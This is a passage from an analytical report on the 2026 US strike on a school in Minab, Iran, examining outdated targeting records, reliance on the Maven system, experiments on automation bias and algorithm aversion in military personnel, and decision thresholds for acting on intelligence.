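| 1 | 98% | 20 |
| 3 | 94% | about 60 |
| 7 | 87% | about 130 |
| 10 | 82% | about 180 |

The 2 percent figure is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that every record was correct to begin with and that no site changes back. Most of the 130 wrong records after seven years might be harmless, because an abandoned depot is often just an empty building. If one in ten had become a school, a clinic or a block of flats, the list would contain 13 such places, and nothing in their entries would distinguish them from the other 987.

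The wrong records are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 sites lie on the edges of towns and change use at 11 percent a year, while the other 900 change at 1 percent. The average is still 2 percent. After seven years, the records would be wrong for about 56 of the 100 town sites and about 61 of the other 900. Analysts with time to re-check only 100 sites would find about 56 errors if they checked the town sites, but only about 12 if they picked sites at random.

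### A school on land that had belonged to a naval base

In 2013, satellite images of Minab, a town in southern Iran, showed a single compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, a fence separated one building, the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, from the rest of the compound, and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News, citing a July 2026 CNN report.

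The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation, dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017 or earlier. It also describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The images are for sale, so none of this evidence depends on anonymous officials. The school was also easy to find without satellites, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

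Officials told Bloomberg that in 2019 at least one American analyst logged remarks about changes to the site in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. CNN's sources gave a similar account. In the version relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a surveillance tool had picked up the changes, so it is unclear whether a person or a program detected them first. All these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both Bloomberg and CNN, so the agreement between the two reports may be weaker confirmation than it seems.

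Two databases supplied the older intelligence, according to Straight Arrow News. The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) is the Pentagon's older store of targeting records. The Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS) is a newer platform that uses AI and will eventually replace MIDB. Moving a record to MARS does not by itself make it more accurate, because the information is still as old as its last observation. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Central Command built the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

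The record had therefore been wrong for nine or ten years by the time of the strike, and another American system had contained the correction for about seven of those years.

### The planning in the last days of February

Almost everything known about the planning comes from anonymous officials, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The aim was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard Corps's naval division was high on the target list.

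Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification as a Guard Corps facility, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in several minutes. The officials didn't say how much of the time saved had been spent checking what was at each site and how much copying data between programs, so it is unclear whether the faster process left out any checks.

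Analysts did not update every record in time. According to Aydogan, CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and that analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. That order makes sense for protecting aircraft, since a missile launcher can move and fire back, but it is close to the worst order for civilians because it leaves buildings until last.

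Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts about records that needed re-checking, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes one source as calling the intelligence behind the school strike "obviously old info". The sources also said that the decision to proceed despite the alerts contributed directly to the school strike, which implies that the Minab record was among those that needed re-checking.

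An alert about age is easy to dismiss when many records carry it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 records are ten years old and the software flags them all. If 2 percent of sites change use each year, about 650 of the 800 records are still correct, and the alert doesn't show which. A commander who ignored every alert would usually be right, but would also approve strikes on about 150 sites that had changed use. An alert reading "there are play markings on the ground" would have been much harder to dismiss, but a person or program would have had to look at the site to produce it.

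The civilian harm mitigation teams that the Pentagon had built up did not take part. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once worked on this and that the administration eliminated around 90 percent of the mission. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

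No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, officials told Bloomberg. They blamed both the staff cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. The review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. The officials could not say whether it would have raised questions about Minab. A reviewer asked to list the civilian buildings next to the compound would probably have found the school, which was open to the public and painted in bright colours. It is less clear whether a reviewer would have got to the site. Reviewing 1,000 sites at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about six working days for ten people and more than 60 for one.

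### The strike and the death toll

Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites an Associated Press investigation that found at least one Tomahawk hit the site. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, says the strike came in the opening hour of the war, when six-year-olds were in class.

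Nobody has produced a final count that all sides accept:

| Who counted | Dead | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers | Aydogan |
| Iranian state media | 168 people, most of them children | Gulf News |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 pupils | Shalev |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children | Straight Arrow News |
| Independent investigators | 157, including 123 children | Shalev |
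| Bloomberg | More than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |

The number 168 appears once as the number of children and once as the total, so somebody has probably misread it. Amnesty's figures match the prosecutor's exactly and may repeat them. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, listing 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child besides the pupils. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in a small partisan outlet, reports that 73 of the 120 pupils were boys, although many news reports called Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school. The strike probably killed a little over 150 people, about 120 of them children. The Los Angeles Times calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

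### What staff expected Maven to catch

Some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, according to the officials in the inquiry. The staff expected it to flag stale information, or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a potential target. Maven did not do this, and the officials could not explain why the staff had expected it to.

Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

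Palantir and the officials can both be right, because a contract determines who has to check a record, while the danger came from users believing the check had already been done. That belief was understandable, since Maven combines many sources into one picture, and a user might well assume that software that combines reports would also detect conflicts between them. But Maven could have detected a conflict with the 2019 note only if the system that held the note was one of its inputs.

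This is over-reliance by omission. The more familiar form of automation bias is following bad advice, such as attacking a farm truck because the software labelled it a launcher. Here the software gave no warning, and people assumed it had checked and found no problem. Researchers have studied both forms in experiments. Omission is harder for the software's users to notice because there is no recommendation to question.

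If staff wrongly believe that the software checks records for age, how much they underestimate the risk depends on how accurate they think the check is. In the list of 1,000 seven-year-old records, 130 are wrong. Suppose staff believe the software flags 90 percent of wrong records and 5 percent of correct ones. They would then expect 13 wrong records and about 826 correct ones to pass without a flag, which would give an unflagged record a 1.5 percent chance of being wrong. If the software never checks for age, every record passes without a flag. An unflagged record looks the same on the screen, but its chance of being wrong is still 13 percent, more than eight times what staff think it is.

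A false belief of this kind can also lead people to skip checks they would otherwise make. If analysts think the software has already checked a site against a recent photograph, they will sensibly spend their time on something else, even if nobody has looked at the site since 2016. A tool that checks nothing can therefore leave a target list worse than it would have been with no tool, although nobody has shown that this happened with the Minab record. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven did not do this before.

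### Three explanations of the same strike

Albergotti's article, published by Semafor in March 2026, blames people and their database. Former military officials told him that the strike was deliberate, planned from a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed changes in the imagery and overlooked public information, or failed to record it. He thinks AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can read far more than people can, and even an internet search would have turned up the school.

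This account fits events up to 2019 better than those that followed. The record was wrong long before anyone fed it into Maven, and no language model or detector caused the error. But Albergotti himself writes that computer vision could compare old and new images of a site only after human reviewers noticed something odd and asked for the comparison, so it couldn't catch an error that nobody suspected. His sources described what AI could have done if somebody had run it on every site. It was already part of the system that recommended Minab, but nobody used it that way. He also wrote before most of the details about warnings and expectations came out. His best-known source, Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned in the same article that people could come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut human review short.

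The officials in the inquiry put more weight on over-reliance. This explains why the error got past analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, if each of them thought an earlier step had dealt with it. But it is also the vaguest explanation. The officials didn't say how many people held this mistaken belief, whether any of them handled the Minab record, or what they would have done without it. With over 1,000 targets to finalise, they might not have checked the school anyway. Besides AI, the officials blamed a series of smaller decisions, including the compressed schedule and the cuts to civilian protection.

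According to CNN's sources, senior commanders knew that records were old and chose to go ahead to save time. This is the only explanation in which the people with the authority to stop the strike had the information they needed to do so. It also weakens the claim that AI would have prevented the strike, since an AI system's warning would have gone to the same commanders under the same deadline.

CNN's account seems to contradict the inquiry's, because if the system issued warnings, staff can't have taken the lack of one to mean that the record had been checked. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the target-development platform and went to senior commanders, but the staff who prepared lists in Maven never saw them. Both could also be true if the staff saw alerts on other records and took the absence of one on the Minab record as a good sign. But if the Minab record carried an alert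 on the Maven screen, the case for over-reliance by omission largely fails, and the problem was that people ignored a correct warning. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

If the 2019 note had reached the main database, the site would probably have come off the list, and nobody would have needed to catch the error in February. But a database of thousands of sites will always contain some errors like this one, so correcting the Minab record would not have protected other schools listed by mistake. If commanders had delayed strikes on fixed sites with old records until somebody checked a recent image, they would have caught the Minab error and probably others. Knowing that Maven did not check the age of records would have helped staff only if they had time to act on it.

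On this evidence, the school got onto the target list because of the outdated record and stayed there mostly because of the decision to skip re-checking. Over-reliance on Maven probably contributed, but there is less evidence for this. Commanders had reason to hurry the campaign as a whole, because delay might have lost them the element of surprise. But the building in Minab could not move, so they could have left it until the second day with comparatively little disadvantage.

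All these sources also have something to protect. Former officials may want to defend a programme they built, serving officers may prefer to blame software or one another, and Palantir sells the software. The satellite images, the missile fragments and the deaths are the only evidence that doesn't depend on these sources.

### The UN finding and the American response

In September 2026, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported on the strike. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

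"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission used interviews with 73 people, satellite imagery, photographs, videos and expert advice, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission had no access to the Pentagon's inquiry. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack next door. It also found that the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm the building's use "went beyond mere negligence". It judged the United States reckless, meaning that it knew about a serious risk and went ahead, rather than merely failing to notice a risk it should have noticed. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises the finding as the United States intentionally targeting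 a school building. The strike on the building was intentional, but the finding of recklessness means that those responsible knew they might be hitting a civilian site, not that they knew it was a school.

The competing explanations affect whether anyone could be found reckless. If commanders received warnings and set them aside, as CNN's sources say, that is evidence that they knew of the risk, and it supports a finding of recklessness. Staff who honestly believed that Maven had checked the records look more negligent than reckless. If a military relies on software without knowing what it checks, many people could therefore have a partial excuse, and nobody might have known enough to be reckless.

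The American government rejected the report without disputing its details. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it did not consider the findings credible and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report and said its own investigation was continuing. The mission can't bring charges, but national courts or the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, could use its findings.

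By then, American officials had given several accounts of the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in March, around the time the New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary finding of outdated data. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. In July, Trump told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

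The Pentagon does not appear to have published its report by early December 2026, though officials have said that it was nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that it would stay private until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to CNN's account as relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but Crust News, citing the same CNN report, says that nobody ever ordered the review.

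In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The House text would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to hand it over, and in October the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

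## Trusting the machine too much or too little: the experiments

Some staff expected Maven to flag stale records before the Minab strike, according to officials in the Pentagon's inquiry. Their account fits a common fear that people will defer to software until their approval means nothing. Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical writers often assume this without evidence. Researchers have now tested American cadets, Australian trainee officers and Israeli military personnel and found less deference than commonly feared, but the test conditions made deference unlikely.

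### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and appropriate reliance

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as the farm truck's label. An error of omission is missing something, such as a launcher under a net, because the software did not flag it.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice when the machine is accurate enough to follow. An analyst might dismiss a correct detection because the same software earlier mistook a tractor for a tank. Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

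Nobody knows at the time whether they are trusting the machine too much or too little, which makes both errors hard to measure. Suppose a detector is right 95 percent of the time and an officer working alone is right 80 percent of the time. An officer who always follows the detector will accept five wrong findings in every 100. A researcher who counted every accepted error as automation bias would record five cases, even though the officer would have made 20 errors working alone. Following wrong advice shows over-reliance only if the user could have told that it was wrong, for example from a clear view of the pipes.

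### The Patriot losses and the USS Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, gave no reply, and the crew fired. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet that the system had reported as a ballistic missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because defaulting to the automated settings was established practice.

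Both losses were errors of commission, but it is less clear that they show a bias in individual soldiers. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. A soldier who follows such training adopts the army's overreliance on the machine.

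The usual example of trusting the machine too little is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the crew, under extreme stress, dismissed a correct finding by the ship's Aegis combat system that the aircraft was an airliner.

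The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending the kind of transponder code airliners use. But crew members told the captain that it was descending and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

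But Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. It displayed positions, altitudes and codes, from which the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airliner's point of departure, because an operator had left the equipment set to query that spot. This was a false association, like linking a stranger's radio to the farm truck. The investigators thought that stress and unconsciously distorting the data to fit an expected attack might explain much of the rest. The crew would have done better to believe the readings, but they did not consider and reject a machine's recommendation, so this is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

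### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of them aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice images with feedback, each person labelled five easier images and five harder ones "friendly" or "enemy", with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most trials they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. A note described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

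The main results cover AI advice on the easier images, where participants could check the features for themselves:

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed 20 of about 258 wrong recommendations, or 8 percent, and the public followed 143 of about 796, or 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which covers only trials with wrong advice, gives nearly the same rates, 8.3 percent for cadets (uncertainty range 4.4 to 12.1 percent) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0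 to 21.3 percent). The two ranges do not overlap.

It is harder to say why the cadets did better. On the practice images they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, and guessing would give 50 percent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a system that supposedly knows more, so part of the cadets' advantage may reflect skill at recognising aircraft. The statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy, but five images are a crude measure of skill.

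Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help, but note that they can't prove it. In their model, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The two groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the cadets took the test three years after the other group, when chatbots had made many more people familiar with AI's mistakes.

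### What the 44 percent for aversion includes

In the published figures, cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms, but the people counted as averse probably include many who agreed with the machine.

The paper describes selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the table appears to include trials in which the AI agreed as well. With 236 cadets, five easier images each and AI advice in 44 percent of trials, there would be about 519 trials with advice, and the table has 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, and the table has 1,592. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore be counted as rejecting correct advice.

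How often cadets rejected correct advice depends on how often their first answers were right. If they were as accurate as in practice, they would have started with the right answer in 199 of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice, and with a wrong one in the other 59. They changed their answer in about 29 of those 59, so they would have rejected correct advice in about 30, or half.

For the public, the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 80 percent if they were as accurate in the test as in practice, and 72 percent if their accuracy rose to 65 percent. These estimates are rough, because time limits and partly hidden features may have changed how well people did. But they suggest that cadets were better than civilians at accepting right advice as well as resisting wrong advice. They also weaken the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both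 groups, because agreement inflated only the aversion count.

Cadets also responded to the note about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told the source was well tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the notes had no connection with whether the advice was right.

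### The nine-country study

The 702 civilians came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The experiment tested whether a little knowledge of AI is more dangerous than none. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most background.

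The curve is least certain at its high-knowledge end, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly. The West Point analysis neither confirms nor contradicts the curve, because its model tested for a steady rise or fall with AI background and could have missed a hump in the middle.

### Australian trainee officers and the labels they ignored

An experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy was closer to the farm truck case because it used detection labels on video. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon and protect colleagues 500 metres away. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. The person carried a rifle or a camera in one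 series, and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

The clips had either no labels or correct or incorrect labels in the style of a commercial system called Athena AI. In the first round, 54 participants saw clear video, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected the clips were too easy, so they blurred and darkened them for another 27 participants. The labels still had no significant effect.

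The participants made mistakes that a label could have prevented. The camera had an unusual shape. In the researchers' model, for clear video with incorrect labels, the chance of a correct decision is 94 percent when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 percent when the same person held the camera. The model's coefficients imply that a correct label would raise the chance in the camera case to only about 35 percent, so most participants would still have fired.

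The report nevertheless describes participants as hesitant to shoot. For clear video, it gives a rate of correct decisions of 96 percent for withholding fire and 69 percent for shooting. The chart's caption indicates that these figures are grouped by what participants did, which reverses their meaning. On that reading, 96 percent of decisions to hold fire were right, while nearly a third of the shots were at somebody with a camera or a phone. This also fits the 32 percent figure for the camera.

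### Why the Australian result does not show that labels have no effect

A non-significant result can mean there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to find one. In the blurred round, 27 people made 324 decisions, about 108 for each kind of labelling. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on a comparison between right and wrong labels would be about 12 percentage points, so an effect on one decision in ten could easily have gone undetected. Participants did worse without labels on the blurred clips of the rifle and camera, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

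The labels were also wrong half the time, which made them no better than a coin toss for telling a rifle from a camera. A participant who noticed this was right to ignore them. Many participants reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a journal article on the same experiment, add that the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong. They caution against concluding that such tools will have no effect in battle.

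Participants' accounts suggest that labels mattered more when the video was blurred. With clear video, participants said in 52 percent of their answers about correct labels that the labels had made no difference. With blurred video, that share fell, and the most common answers were that correct labels had helped (38 percent) and that incorrect labels had hurt (45 percent). People are often wrong about what influenced them, but a pilot study by the same team also suggested that labels had some influence.

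Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were overwhelmingly sure of their decisions even when they were wrong, and more so with blurred video than with clear. Asking these gunners how sure they were would have done little to help a commander decide whether to overrule them.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in July. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a real AI decision support system for targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The project's University of Haifa page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the basic comparison, in which participants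 receive intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts and assess it.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, and the gap was widest when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. The paper's abstract calls the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" (reproduced on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog; Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

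"Aversion" may be too strong a word. Preferring human intelligence is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports how reliable either source was or whether any of the recommendations were wrong. An officer who wants better evidence from software before a strike that could kill many civilians may be relying on it appropriately. Both accounts also omit the size of the gap, and with 2,015 participants, even a fairly small difference can be statistically significant.

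Military personnel in the experiment approved fewer strikes on the AI's intelligence than on the analysts', using a system modelled on one their own forces use. This counts against a simple form of the fear, that personnel defer to anything that comes from a computer.

### How over-trust can still occur in war

Reports from Gaza describe human checks that lasted less than a minute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes these to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce and approve targets, and tired analysts. The experiments mainly address automation bias, since a participant who examines a dozen cases in a quiet room has no quota to meet and no colleague waiting for an answer.

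Participants at West Point and in Australia could also see the wing or the rifle and compare it with the machine's answer. A commander who sees a red symbol on a map may have no image to compare it with. Such a commander might trust their own eyes as much as the cadets did and still follow the machine, because they have no other evidence.

Attention also affects how well people monitor automation. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system that detected engine faults in a simulated aircraft. When that was their only task, they caught its failures very efficiently. When they also had to fly the aircraft and manage its fuel, they missed many more, particularly if the automation had been consistently reliable until then. By contrast, the cadets had only one aircraft to identify at a time, and the Australians had only one person to watch.

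None of the three military experiments properly tested errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment, where participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. The Australian clips without labels come closer, but labels were missing so often that participants would not have come to expect the software to flag every weapon. Asking people to approve or reject recommendations also does not show whether they would notice a school that the software had failed to mention.

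Earlier work on civilians suggests that omission is a serious problem. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to prompt them, students who had it missed about 40 percent of events visible on their instruments. Students without it missed about 3 percent. The students were neither pilots nor soldiers, but staff who expected Maven to flag stale records would have been in much the same position.

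Officers' reluctance to accept individual AI recommendations also does not limit the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky compares people who find 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the human recommendations and only 40 percent of the AI's, switching to the AI system would raise the number of strikes from 80 a year to 7,300.

### Whether more accurate systems produce more automation bias

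Kahn and colleagues write that higher accuracy paradoxically makes automation bias more likely. They base this on a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, but the passage they quote compares constant accuracy with varying accuracy. People made more errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy, which gives its users regular reminders to check. The finding therefore shows a danger in steady accuracy, but doesn't establish that a system with 98 percent accuracy causes more errors than one with 80 percent.

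It is still plausible that people check less as a machine improves. Even then, the total number of errors could go down. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and users catch half the errors of a mediocre system but only a tenth of the errors of a good one:

| System | Wrong recommendations | Errors users catch | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | 200 | 100 | 100 |
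| 98% accurate | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| The same system when fog cuts its accuracy to 80% | 200 | 20 | 180 |

Users follow 90 percent of the good system's wrong recommendations and 50 percent of the mediocre system's, so by the usual measure automation bias is worse with the good system. But they make far fewer mistakes with it as long as it stays good. The last row shows the dangerous case, in which fog has cut the good system's accuracy back to 80 percent. Its users have learned not to check, so they now make nearly twice as many mistakes as users of the mediocre system.

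Whether people would adjust in time is an open question. The Australians stopped trusting the labels as soon as they saw one that was wrong, which suggests that people can adjust very fast. But a detector's users often can't see its mistakes as the Australians could.

### Whether explanations help people judge or only persuade them

*Black Box Warfare* found that explanations narrowed the gap between AI and human intelligence. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the version with explanations showed three points of source data for each strike. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap, but the abstract says only that explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

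Narrowing the gap is an improvement only if people accept more of the right recommendations without accepting more of the wrong ones. Suppose that 80 of a system's 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Explanation that helps people check | 72 | 4 | 76 |

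Both explanations raise approvals by a similar amount, but one leads to four times as many wrongful strikes as the other. A researcher who measured only willingness to strike would miss this difference. To detect it, researchers would have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count those approvals separately. It is not clear that the Israeli experiments did this, so they show that explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's intelligence, but not whether people judged it more accurately.

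Research outside the military gives reason for caution about AI explanations. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested them on people judging the tone of product reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. But Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance on a maze-solving AI when they made its answers easier to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which similarly found that the designs that work best get users to verify the output themselves, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

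For the farm truck, a list of reasons such as "long tubes, radio nearby, former depot" would probably make a commander more willing to accept the wrong label, because every item is true. A close-up of the tubes, next to pictures of a real launcher and an irrigation truck, would give the commander a chance to see the mistake.

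## Acting quickly: when a finding is good enough to act on

An officer who knows how far to trust a machine's finding must still decide what action it justifies. In the example with 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, a detection had a 48 percent chance of being right, which is high enough to justify moving a drone but too low to justify firing a missile.

### What makes a finding actionable

Whether intelligence is "actionable" depends on the intelligence itself, what somebody wants to do with it and how soon they have to decide. Soldiers often use the word as if it described only the intelligence. A finding is actionable for a particular decision if acting on it by the deadline can be expected to do less harm than holding back.

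Decision theory turns this into a threshold. Let p be the probability that the truck is a launcher, C1 the cost of acting wrongly (killing a farmer), and C2 the cost of wrongly holding back (letting a real launcher go). Firing is a mistake only if the truck isn't a launcher, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. The expected cost of holding back is p × C2. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which is the same as p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2).

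If the commander considers killing the farmer 19 times as bad as letting a launcher go, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 95 percent. Other decisions about the same truck need much less certainty. The cost ratios here are invented:

| Decision | C1 to C2 | Threshold | Is 48 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone for another look | 1 to 9 | 10% | Yes |
| Tell nearby troops to take cover | 1 to 4 | 20% | Yes |
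| Pull an artillery battery off another task | 1 to 1 | 50% | Not quite |
| Fire a missile | 19 to 1 | 95% | No |

C1 and C2 are judgements, and they change with the situation. If the launcher is about to fire at a crowded barracks, C2 may be as large as C1, and the threshold for firing would drop to 50 percent. Commanders under threat therefore act on weaker evidence, often rightly. But anyone who wants to fire can also keep imagining a worse attack, raising C2 until the threshold falls below whatever probability they have.

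The law limits this kind of reasoning. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they are in doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a house or a school, they must presume that it is civilian. The protocol doesn't set a numerical threshold for doubt.

The formula also requires the real probability, and an overconfident detector's score is higher than that. The formula covers only mistaken identity, so the commander has to separately weigh the harm to civilians near a real launcher.

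### When another look is worth the delay

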